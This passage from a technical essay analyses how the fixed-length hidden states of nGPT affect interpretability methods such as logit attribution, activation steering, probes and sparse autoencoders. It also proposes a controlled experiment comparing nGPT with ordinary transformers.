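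The step sizes also seem to adapt to depth. In the 36-layer model that Loshchilov and colleagues trained, the averages were lower, at 0.20 for attention and 0.32 for the MLP. The same calculation gives a factor of 0.878 per layer and a final weight of 0.9% for the embedding, almost the same as with 24 layers. Two models are too few to establish a rule, and the calculation uses average step sizes and assumes right angles throughout.

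Information with a small weight may still be present in the state, because later blocks can read it and write it back. If an attention output has a cosine of 0.3 with the state instead of 0, then at α = 0.25 the old state's weight falls from 0.949 to 0.873, but the cosine between the old and new states rises from 0.949 to 0.961, because the output itself contains some of the old state. The weights measure only what is carried forward directly, without passing through later blocks. If the first MLP has a weight of 0.5%, it has little direct effect on the logits, but it may still affect them a great deal through later blocks.

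### Attributing a logit to a block

Direct logit attribution uses this decomposition to split a token's logit into contributions from earlier components. If e_t is the output embedding of token t and s_t its logit scale, then

z_t = s_t w_0 (e_t · h_0) + s_t w_1 (e_t · b_1) + … + s_t w_N (e_t · b_N)

With a logit scale of 60.8 and a weight of 0.506, an output from the last MLP that has a cosine of 0.2 with a token's embedding adds 60.8 × 0.506 × 0.2, or about 6.2, to that token's logit. An MLP output ten layers earlier with the same cosine adds only 0.8 because its weight is smaller. Comparing the cosines alone would wrongly suggest that the two MLPs contributed equally.

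The contributions add up exactly, but they don't predict how the logits change when a component is removed. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compare two measures of a component's effect. Direct logit attribution keeps the normalization factor from the original run. The direct effect is measured by subtracting the component from the final state, normalizing again and comparing the logits. The two measures differed by about 49% on average for attention heads in GPT-2 Small, but they matched after the researchers removed LayerNorm.

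The gap between attribution and direct effect can be large for nGPT's last blocks because their weights are large. Suppose a token has a logit of 12, of which the last MLP contributes 2. Subtracting that contribution leaves a logit of 10. But if the MLP's output is at right angles to everything else, the remaining state has a length of 0.862, and normalizing it raises the logit to 11.6. The direct effect is then 0.4 instead of 2. If the MLP had contributed 1, removing it would have raised the logit from 12 to 12.8. In the equal sum, where each component has a weight of one seventh, renormalization would raise the logit from 10 to only 10.1.

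Normalizing multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it changes the model's confidence but not the ranking of the tokens. Some of what looks like a contribution to one token is therefore a change in the model's overall confidence. Comparing the logits of two tokens helps to separate the two effects, although the difference between the logits is also multiplied by that factor.

In nGPT, skipping a block in the middle of the network during the forward pass gives a different result from subtracting its output from the final sum, even if the later outputs stay fixed. In an ordinary model, the two results would be the same. An nGPT MLP's update shrinks the older content by a factor of 0.862, and skipping the MLP removes that shrinkage. If the later outputs are still at right angles to the state, everything written before the skipped MLP gains 16% in weight, while everything written after it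 keeps its old weight. Subtracting the output at the end and normalizing raises all the remaining weights by the same factor. An analyst therefore has to specify which kind of removal an attribution is supposed to predict.

nGPT also normalizes inside each block. Attention sums the outputs of its heads and scales the total to length one, so the heads share a scaling factor that depends on all of them. If two heads have outputs at right angles with lengths of 3 and 4, their contributions to the block's output have lengths of 0.6 and 0.8. Removing the first head increases the second's contribution to 1. The hidden units of an MLP share a factor in the same way. Ordinary pre-norm blocks don't have this step, so removing a head doesn't change the contributions of the other heads in that block. Attribution to single heads or units is therefore less reliable in nGPT than attribution to whole blocks,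 unless the analyst also holds this factor fixed.

### Step sizes and logit scales that differ between entries

The standard nGPT has a separate step size for each of the d entries of the state. The decomposition is still exact, but each weight becomes a list of d numbers. An early contribution may shrink little in entries with small step sizes and almost vanish in others, so it no longer points in its original direction by the end.

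If two entries have step sizes of 0.2 and 0.3 and a block writes nothing to either, the update multiplies their old values by 0.8 and 0.7 before the common rescaling. A feature along (1, 1) becomes (0.8, 0.7), and one along (1, −1) becomes (0.8, −0.7). The angle between them shrinks from 90 to 82 degrees. Only features that lie along a single entry, such as (1, 0), keep their direction.

Because of this, a feature's direction found at one layer may be wrong a few layers later, even if no block has written to that feature. Separate step sizes could also lead features to line up with single entries of the state during training, though experiments would have to show whether they do. With one step size per block, the update rule would not favor such alignment, because the update would look the same in any rotated coordinate system.

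A model with a single step size for each block avoids both complications, but its loss is about 0.2% higher. Each update rotates the state within the plane containing the old state and the block's output, and any two features that the block does not write to keep the same ratio. Loshchilov and colleagues trained such a model, and its learned step sizes averaged 0.30 and 0.36. With these values, the calculation above would give the embedding a final weight of about 0.5%.

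The logit scales cause a similar difficulty at the output, because each token has its own scale. Suppose one token's output embedding has a cosine of 0.20 with the state and a scale of 60, and another's has a cosine of 0.18 and a scale of 70. Their logits are 12 and 12.6, so the second token is 1.8 times as likely, although the first token's embedding is closer to the state. The nearest output embeddings therefore do not always belong to the most likely tokens.

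Ordinary models have the same property in a less visible form. Loshchilov and Ginsburg point out that the lengths of their output embeddings act as logit scales. nGPT stores these scales separately, so analysts can inspect them or leave them out. If nGPT used a single learned scale for the whole vocabulary, ranking tokens by cosine would give the same order as ranking them by probability.

### Features that share a fixed length

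If a state contains several features at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosines with the state can add up to at most one. A hundred equally strong features could therefore have cosines of no more than 0.1 each. At that limit, when one feature gets stronger, the others must on balance get weaker.

For example, let f₁ and f₂ be two features at right angles, with cosines of 0.6 and 0.8. A block now outputs f₁ alone, and the step size is 0.25. The update gives

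0.75 · (0.6, 0.8) + 0.25 · (1, 0) = (0.70, 0.60)

and after normalization the state is (0.76, 0.65). The reading for f₂ has fallen from 0.80 to 0.65, although the block wrote nothing about it. An analyst who tracked f₂ alone might conclude that the block had suppressed it.

In an ordinary model, the stored amount of f₂ would have stayed the same, but f₂ would still have shrunk in the normalized copy that the next block reads. So in both designs, writing to one feature can shrink another. In nGPT this shrinkage appears in the state itself, while the ordinary stream preserves absolute amounts, which an analyst can use to check whether any block has written to the feature.

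For nGPT, the decomposition can also be used to find why f₂ fell. The dot product of f₂ with each weighted term shows whether a block wrote against f₂ or older terms were rescaled. When each block has a single step size, a quicker check is to compare f₂ with features unrelated to the block's output. If they all fall by the same factor, crowding is the likely cause.

Guda describes a similar constraint in ordinary models, though they obey it only approximately and nGPT has to obey it exactly. If norms at a given layer are nearly equal, the model cannot separate information by magnitude, so it has to encode the next prediction, the context and everything else in directions. In the eighteen models he studied, on prompts that call for a one-word answer, the variation closest to the predicted token's direction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of the thousands available. Most of the remaining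 variation pointed away from the output, where it interferes little with the prediction.

A block that strengthens f₁ can keep f₂ at its old level by including some of f₂ in its output, which weakens some third direction instead. The added f₂ only compensates for the rescaling, but someone who reads block outputs one by one could mistake it for a computation about f₂.

### When independent parts of a state interfere

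Competition matters most when a block needs to read one part of the state without being affected by the rest. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) study this problem for ordinary pre-norm transformers in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*. Their example is the induction circuit, in which attention heads work together to continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared before, the circuit predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". One step in the circuit looks up the previous token, which requires only information about position.

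Suppose the state is a sum of separate parts, x = x_pos + x_type, for a token's position and identity. A linear projection P can pick out the position part. But pre-norm divides the whole state by its length first, so the head receives

P(x / ‖x‖) = x_pos / ‖x_pos + x_type‖

If the identity and position parts are perpendicular and each has length one, the position part has length 0.71 after normalization. For another token in the same position, with an identity part of length two, the position part has length 0.45, so the reading of a token's position depends on its identity.

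For a query, this changes only how sharply the head attends, because it multiplies all the scores by the same factor. For keys, it can change the order of the scores, since each token's key has its own factor. A head that concentrates on one token can then switch to the wrong one, which Menary and colleagues call circuit collapse. They prove that the parts of the state can stay fully independent under pre-norm only if each has a constant length and all are at right angles to one another. Each part then lies on its own sphere and loses one dimension. They also analyze an alternative, QKV-Norm, which normalizes queries, keys and values after the projection instead of normalizing the state before it. With QKV-Norm, the parts only need to be linearly independent.

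The researchers tested both designs on small models trained to add numbers. In the pre-norm model, 90% of the norms at the attention heads were within 20% of the median, which is roughly the structure the theory requires. When they added 11% artificial noise to the lengths of queries and keys, 1% of the sharply focused heads' attention patterns collapsed. They did not observe the interference occurring naturally and acknowledge that its importance in real models remains to be shown.

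The same geometry applies to nGPT, even though its state has a constant length and reading it involves no division. Because the total length is always one, the parts can vary independently only if each has a constant length. Otherwise, a longer identity part leaves less length for the position part. Pre-norm introduces this interference when a block reads the state, whereas in nGPT it is already in the state after each update.

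What happens next depends on which component reads it:

- Queries and keys are largely protected, because nGPT normalizes them after the projection, as QKV-Norm does. If a head's query and key matrices read only the position part, shrinking that part by half leaves the normalized query and key unchanged. This is another argument for keeping QK normalization.
- Values have no normalization of their own. A token whose position part has shrunk passes on a shorter value, which counts for less beside the values from other tokens and heads.
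- The MLP's hidden units respond to the cosines themselves. If both inputs to a SwiGLU unit read the same feature, and its cosine falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the unit's output falls to about a quarter (for d = 1,024 and scaling factors of one). Units that read other features do not shrink with it, so the block's final normalization cannot undo the change.

The normalization that protects queries and keys also removes information about magnitude, so a head that reads only one feature can detect the feature's sign but not its strength. To distinguish a strong presence from a weak one, the head needs a second direction for comparison. If the part it reads is nearly absent, normalization also magnifies whatever else leaks through the projection.

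Cleaner separation does not necessarily produce a better model. In the addition task, the QKV-Norm model did about as well as the pre-norm model on familiar problems (91.0% of tokens correct against 91.4%) but worse on more complex ones (46.8% against 66.7%). nGPT differs from both designs, so these figures do not predict its accuracy. They show that a design that in theory has fewer geometric restrictions can still learn a less general solution.

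### Adding a vector to the state

Analysts often test a direction by changing it. In activation steering, they add a multiple of a feature's direction to the state while the model runs and observe whether its behavior changes as expected. In nGPT they should normalize the result immediately, since the next block expects an input of length one. Adding a·f to a unit state at an angle θ from f, and then normalizing, produces a new angle θ′ with

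tan θ′ = sin θ / (cos θ + a)

The same addition can have very different effects. The table shows them for a = 0.5.

| Angle from f before | Angle from f after | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 20.1° | 9.9° |
| 90° | 63.4° | 26.6° |
| 120° | 90° | 30° |
| 150° | 126.2° | 23.8° |
| 180° | 180° | 0° |

For any a below one, the turn cannot exceed the angle whose sine is a, which is 30 degrees here. A state that points directly away from f does not turn.

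In an ordinary model, the formula contains a/r in place of a, where r is the state's norm. The right strength then depends on the model, the layer and the token. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the strength needed for a given effect varied greatly between models, and that Gemma required a much wider search. nGPT removes this source of variation, and only the starting angle remains. To reach a chosen cosine γ from a starting cosine of cos θ, the analyst needs

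a = γ sin θ / √(1 − γ²) − cos θ

which is their formula with r = 1. For a target of 0.5, the strength is 0.37 if the starting cosine is 0.2, and 0.77 if it is −0.2. A fixed strength would still leave different tokens at different cosines.

Steering toward a feature also weakens the rest of the state. Raising the feature's cosine from 0 to 0.7 reduces all content at right angles to it by 29%. Removing a feature whose cosine was 0.6 and then normalizing makes the rest of the state 25% stronger, so a change in behavior may come from the strengthened features as well as the missing one.

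*Angular Steering* (2025) avoids this by rotating the state within a fixed plane. The rotation preserves the state's length and leaves the part of the state perpendicular to the plane unchanged. But it can't change the length of the state's projection onto the plane. If that length is 0.3, no rotation can raise the state's cosine with a feature direction in the plane above 0.3.

Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that in ordinary models too, a strong concept in a state of fixed length leaves too little room for other information. They steered states to a cosine of 0.7 and compared keeping the original norm with raising it by 20%. The longer states reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered behavior hardly changed.

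The architecture suggests that lengthening a state may help by weakening later blocks' responses to an unusual state, rather than by providing extra room. The next block's normalized input stays the same, but later outputs change the state's direction less. In nGPT, the next update would erase any added length, but an analyst could test this explanation by lowering the step sizes after the edit. For a single update with a step size of 0.25, giving the old state 20% more weight is equivalent to using a step size of 0.22.

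Edits fade with depth, just as early contributions do. If an analyst adds a vector after layer 18 of 24 in nGPT, and later outputs are at right angles to the state, only 30% of the vector's weight reaches the output directly. An ordinary residual stream growing at GPT-2 XL's rate would keep 77%. The same edit may therefore look weaker in nGPT even if both models use the feature in the same way. A fair comparison has to match the change in angle at both the edited layer and the final layer.

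## What experiments show about interpretability, and how to test it

Very few experiments have tested whether a fixed-length state makes a language model easier to understand. No published study appears to have trained probes or sparse autoencoders on an nGPT-style language model, steered one, or traced a circuit in one. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.) One obstacle has been access to trained models. Yamauchi and Aizawa knew of no public weights for a full-scale nGPT when they published *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* in early 2026, so anyone who wanted to study one had to train it first.

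Small arithmetic models are a partial exception. Researchers have found Fourier circuits in networks with a spherical state, but *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) could not isolate the sphere as the cause of their fast generalization. For language models, the direct evidence consists of a few summary statistics and one study of a single nGPT block.

### What the designers measured

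Loshchilov and colleagues inspected their models after 100,000 training steps. If the token embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, the cosines between pairs of them would nearly all be close to zero. The researchers found a wider range of cosines and concluded that the embeddings form clusters, possibly because of natural patterns in language. In the ordinary transformer, embedding lengths varied widely and the dot products between embeddings tended to be higher. Its input embeddings also stretched much further in some directions than others, especially in the larger model.

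A plot of cosines doesn't show which tokens lie close together, and it can't distinguish clusters from a component that all embeddings share. If every embedding had a cosine of 0.3 with one common direction and were otherwise random, each pair would have a cosine of about 0.09 without any clusters. A claim about meaning would require looking at the neighbors of particular tokens and comparing them with those in an ordinary model, since ordinary embeddings also tend to place related words together.

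In both models, the average step size was larger for the MLPs than for attention (0.37 versus 0.25 in the 24-layer model). Loshchilov and colleagues suggest that this is because MLPs have more parameters and may therefore make better predictions. But a larger step size does not always change the state more, because the change also depends on the angle between the block's output and the state. At a step size of 0.37, an MLP output 45 degrees from the state turns the state by 16.4 degrees, while at 0.25, an attention output at right angles to the state turns it by 18.4 degrees. These angles would have to be measured on real text to find out which block changes the state more.

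The averages also don't show how step sizes vary between entries. A mean of 0.25 could come from 1,024 equal step sizes, or from half of them near zero and half near 0.5. Because step sizes are the same for every input, they cannot show what a block does with a particular sentence. They would be most informative if all of a block's step sizes were close to zero, because the block would then barely change the state, whatever it computed. None of these statistics identifies a feature or a circuit, or shows that a prediction depends on one.

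### The emotion study

Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle, with similar ones such as joy and excitement side by side and opposites across from each other. Yamauchi and Aizawa tested whether a language model's representations of emotional texts could form such a circle. They placed twelve emotions at 30-degree intervals and added one transformer block, called a head, to each of six pretrained models. The head was either an ordinary block or an nGPT block. They scaled the final sentence vector to length one in both cases, so the two versions differed mainly inside the block.

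They trained each head with three different loss functions:

- SINCERE pushes texts with different emotions apart, however closely related the emotions are.
- SoftCSE also pushes them apart, but less strongly for neighbors on the circle.
- CircularCSE trains the cosine between two texts to match the angle between their emotions, so the target is 0.87 for neighbors and −1 for opposites.

The table shows results for three of the models, averaged over four datasets. The clustering score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well an automatic grouping of the vectors recovers the emotion labels. The circle score is the correlation between distances among the vectors and distances on the psychologists' circle, with extra distance added between positive and negative emotions.

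| Model and loss | Clustering, ordinary head | Clustering, nGPT head | Circle, ordinary head | Circle, nGPT head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mE5, SINCERE | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.317 | 0.221 |
| mE5, SoftCSE | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.477 | 0.499 |
| mE5, CircularCSE | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.757 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, SINCERE | 0.756 | 0.739 | 0.305 | 0.545 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, SoftCSE | 0.751 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.708 |
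| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, CircularCSE | 0.643 | 0.659 | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SINCERE | 0.725 | 0.577 | 0.358 | 0.425 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SoftCSE | 0.710 | 0.516 | 0.548 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CircularCSE | 0.579 | 0.382 | 0.728 | 0.708 |

With CircularCSE, the loss function produced the circle, and an ordinary block learned it about as well as an nGPT block; the choice of head changed the circle score by at most 0.02. With the other two losses, the nGPT head had a higher circle score in five of six cases, sometimes by a wide margin. This is the best available sign that keeping vectors at a fixed length might favor a geometry people recognize.

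The nGPT head also separated the emotions less well in seven of the nine comparisons, and much less well on Llama. Yamauchi and Aizawa suspect that models trained to generate text store more information in vector length, which the nGPT head discards. Alternatively, the nGPT head may have learned more slowly. Before training, the Qwen model had a circle score of 0.522, and training an ordinary head with SINCERE lowered it to 0.305. A head that had changed less during training would keep a higher circle score and a lower clustering score. This could explain the Qwen result but not the Llama one, where the untrained model's circle score was only 0.217. All runs used one random seed and the same learning rate, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

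Yamauchi and Aizawa also plotted the heads' intermediate vectors in two dimensions. In the ordinary head, the MLP's long output vectors dominated the result, and each emotion formed a stretched, nearly straight cluster. In the nGPT head, attention and the MLP produced similar arrangements, and the clusters had more complicated shapes. They infer that directions on the sphere encode combinations of concepts rather than single ones, which would make the directions harder to interpret.

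Part of this contrast follows from removing length, because vectors that differ only in length form a line in ordinary space but a single point on the sphere. Removing length does not explain the complicated shapes, but flattening 2,560 dimensions into two can also distort shapes. The maps are therefore a reason to test whether nGPT's directions are simpler than an ordinary model's, rather than assume they are.

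### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

In the closest controlled comparison on a complete language model, Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2, whereas a normalized transformer fixes the length of its states. Each LayerNorm divides a state by the standard deviation of its entries, which differs from token to token. They replaced this number with a constant, which made the operation linear. Making this change in every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they changed them one by one during 300 to 800 steps of further training. They added a penalty that kept the standard deviations similar across tokens, and trained a control model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact.

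On web text similar to the extra training data, the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm had a slightly higher loss than the controls, by 0.067 for the smallest model and 0.025 for the largest. The largest model without LayerNorm also failed badly on a few unusual texts.

Direct logit attribution became exact, whereas its average error was 49% in the original GPT-2 Small and 58% in the control model. This follows because the logits were now a linear function of the final state, so subtracting one term from that state removes exactly that term's contribution to the logits. nGPT lacks this property because it still divides the state by its length after every block.

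A second method, attribution patching, did not improve. It approximates activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy an internal state from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. Testing every state this way takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each difference between the states by the gradient of the output, which treats the network as linear near its current state.

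Many researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the errors in this estimate. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small must identify who receives something. Removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimate's accuracy, which changed by an average of −0.026 per layer (standard deviation 0.082). They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the network probably cause the errors.

The function σ used in gates shows how this can happen. At an input of −4 its slope is 0.018, so a straight-line estimate of the change in σ from −4 to +4 is 8 × 0.018, or 0.14. The actual change is 0.96. The softmax in attention has similar flat and steep regions. nGPT keeps these sources of error and adds a normalization after every block, so there is no reason to expect attribution patching to work better on it.

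Removing LayerNorm also disabled the "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium's last MLP. These neurons write long vectors that affect all logits about equally. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the neurons have little direct effect on the prediction. But they lengthen the state, and the final LayerNorm then shrinks everything else in it, which makes the prediction less confident. When Baroni and colleagues held each of the three strongest confidence neurons at its average value, the original model's loss rose, while the loss of the model without LayerNorm did not change. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident.

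nGPT could contain neurons that work this way, because its last normalization also shrinks existing content when a block writes in an unused direction. Researchers would need a different way to find them. The usual search looks for neurons with long output vectors, and in nGPT all output vectors have length one.

### How much the constraint changes

Forcing a model's states to have equal lengths may make little difference to someone interpreting them if the lengths within a layer are already nearly equal in ordinary models. Guda measured these lengths in seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, using 40 prompts that call for a one-word answer. The standard deviation of the length was only 2.3% to 3.6% of the mean. For vectors of independent random entries, this ratio would be 1/√(2d), where d is the model's width, or 1.1% for d = 4,096. The models' ratios were about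 two to three times this baseline and shrank with width at roughly the predicted rate.

When the norms of a layer's states have a spread of 3%, dividing each state by the layer's average norm instead of its own gives a cosine of 0.29 or 0.31 where the true value is 0.30. Fixing the length of such states would therefore barely improve the measurement.

Aparin and Gaintseva found a wider spread, 53%, in Gemma 2 9B. With that spread, the same shortcut could turn 0.30 into anything from 0.14 to 0.46. They attribute it to Gemma's extra normalization of block outputs, yet two other Gemma models were among those with narrow spreads in Guda's study. The prompts probably matter too, since Guda's were short and similar, while Aparin and Gaintseva drew theirs from ten collections of text. Measuring the same models on both sets of prompts would show how much the choice of prompts affects the spread.

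The first token of a text is a more consistent exception. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that its norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at the third layer, close to ten times that of other tokens. Many attention heads focus on this token, apparently as a default when no other token is relevant. In the model without LayerNorm, its norm stayed between about 300 and 500, but the share of heads that gave it at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%. nGPT fixes the length of every token's vector, so the first token's norm can't be an outlier, but many heads may well still focus on it.

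A narrow spread in norms can also hide variation that matters. Guda notes that ordinary models have "massive activations", a few entries with very large values that stay roughly constant across inputs. Suppose one entry is always 100 and the rest of the state has a length of 20, 30 or 40. The total norm is then 102, 104 or 108, which varies by about 3%, although the part that carries the information doubles in length. An analyst should therefore measure the spread again after removing such entries.

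A model may use even a weak signal in the length of its vectors. In Pythia-410M, Vardhan and Teja found a correlation of 0.14 between the length of a token's vector and the token's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. That accounts for only 2% of the variation in depth, but the changes in length that made the model worse at subject-verb agreement also removed most of this correlation. If an nGPT uses this information, it has to store it as a direction, where a probe might find it more easily.

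### Training the models for a fair test

A fair test would compare pairs of models, each made up of an nGPT and an ordinary transformer with QK normalization. Both models in a pair should have the same size, tokenizer, training data and data order, but the learning rate should be tuned separately for each design. Models with about 0.5 billion parameters would be large enough to show realistic language behavior and small enough to train several times. With six pairs, each using a different random seed, all six would differ in the same direction by chance only 3% of the time.

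The two models in a pair should reach the same loss, because a better model may have different features whatever its architecture. If nGPT learns 1.3 times as fast, an ordinary model trained on 20 billion tokens would match an nGPT trained on about 15 billion. Both training runs should complete their learning-rate decay. A second nGPT trained on all 20 billion tokens would show whether any difference comes from the amount of training text rather than the architecture.

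The most important control is to analyze the ordinary model twice, once with its raw states and once with every state scaled to length one and the learned gains folded into the weights that follow. If nGPT is easier to read than the raw model but no easier than the rescaled one, analysts can get the same benefit by dividing the ordinary model's states by their norm, without training a different architecture.

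Any advantage that remains could still come from the unit-length weights. A third design, with constrained weights and an ordinary residual stream, would help separate their effect from that of the normalized residual stream. An nGPT with a single step size per block would also be worth including, because separate step sizes for each coordinate change a feature's direction from layer to layer.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

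Probes for part of speech, grammatical depth, sentiment and truthfulness would measure how much of this information the hidden states contain. Within one layer, probe accuracy is unlikely to differ much between nGPT and an ordinary model, since probes on ordinary models lose almost no accuracy when researchers discard the length of the state vectors. Training a probe at one layer and applying it unchanged several layers later would reveal more. If fixed lengths keep features comparable across layers, the probe should lose less accuracy in nGPT than in the rescaled ordinary model.

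Sparse autoencoders need more care, because vector length affects how they train. They are usually trained to minimize the squared error in reconstructing a state, so a token with ten times the norm of the others counts about a hundred times as much. The LessWrong forum post *normalizing sparse autoencoders* argues that the standard design handles inputs of varying norm poorly. Training every autoencoder on unit-length states would prevent nGPT from scoring better only because its states already have equal norms. The autoencoders should also have the same number of features, the same number active at once, and the same training text.

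One common measure replaces a state with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compares the rise in the model's loss with the rise when zeros replace the state. A vector of zeros has no direction, so it isn't a valid state in nGPT. The average state, scaled back to length one, would be a better reference point for both designs. If the loss is 2.9 normally, 3.1 with the reconstruction and 9.9 with the average state, the reconstruction avoids 97% of the loss increase that the average state causes.

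Researchers often judge the features by showing a language model texts that activate a feature and having it write an explanation. They then score the explanation by whether it lets a model recognize where the feature is active in other texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined such scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

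In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, particularly at the larger sizes. A random network still gives each word a consistent representation, so an autoencoder can find easily explained features, such as one that is active only on a particular word. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, the scores fell to near chance.

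Heap and colleagues did distinguish trained models from random ones with a different measure, the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. Entropy is higher when the activity is spread more widely. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. The entropy rose with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in random models.

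The test therefore needs random versions of both designs, including two of nGPT. The first is a newly initialized nGPT, which has step sizes of 0.05. If all block outputs are at right angles to the state, the token's embedding still has a weight of 94% in the state after 24 layers, so an autoencoder would mostly recover the token embeddings and could get excellent scores. The second version is a fairer control because it keeps the trained step sizes and scaling factors, and replaces only the weight vectors and embeddings with random unit vectors.

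The relevant measure is how much each trained model improves on its random-weight version. Suppose nGPT scores 0.80 after training and 0.78 with random weights, while the ordinary model scores 0.76 and 0.65. nGPT has the higher score, but training added only 0.02 to it, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary model. Its advantage would then reflect the architecture more than anything the network had learned.

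### Interventions

Attribution should predict what happens when researchers remove a component. For each block and each attention head, they can compare the two using the error measure of Baroni and colleagues:

error = mean |attribution − effect| / mean |effect|

A component's effect should be measured as the change in the difference between two tokens' logits, both when the component is subtracted from the final state and when it is skipped during the forward pass. Results for heads and whole blocks should go in separate columns because the heads of an nGPT block share a normalization. The same prompts can be used to compare attribution patching with full activation patching.

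Steering tests whether a direction influences behavior as its label suggests. Researchers would find each direction in the same way in both models, then rotate the hidden states until their cosine similarity with it is, for example, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. As Aparin and Gaintseva did, they should measure the intended change in behavior together with perplexity on unrelated text and accuracy on general-knowledge questions. They should also compare the models when the same share of the edit reaches the final layer, because edits fade faster in nGPT. Edits of the same strength along random directions would show how much damage any edit does.

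Because hidden states in the normalized model have a fixed length, a steering strength tuned once should work elsewhere. To test this, researchers could tune the strength at one layer on one set of prompts, then apply it unchanged to other layers and prompts. For the ordinary model, they should express the strength as a fraction of each state's norm.

### What would count as a result

It would be best to fix the criteria before training, because with so many measurements, each design is bound to do better on some. The table compares nGPT with the rescaled ordinary model at equal loss.

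| Measure | Evidence for the constraint | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | A probe from one layer stays accurate over more layers | Accuracy falls as fast or faster |
| Sparse autoencoders | The same loss with fewer active features, and a larger improvement over random weights | More active features needed, or high scores that the random version shares |
| Attribution | Smaller errors when predicting the effect of removing blocks or heads | Equal or larger errors |
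| Steering | One strength works across layers and prompts, with fewer side effects | More damage to other text for the same change in behavior |

The last two rows should count most, because they test whether an analyst's account of the model predicts what the model does. If probes and autoencoders improved but these predictions did not, the features would be easier to label, but analysts would not understand the computation any better. A convincing case for the constraint would need a clear improvement in attribution or steering in all six pairs, without a loss in the other. If the rescaled ordinary model did equally well on everything, the fixed length would help interpretability only by letting analysts skip the rescaling step.
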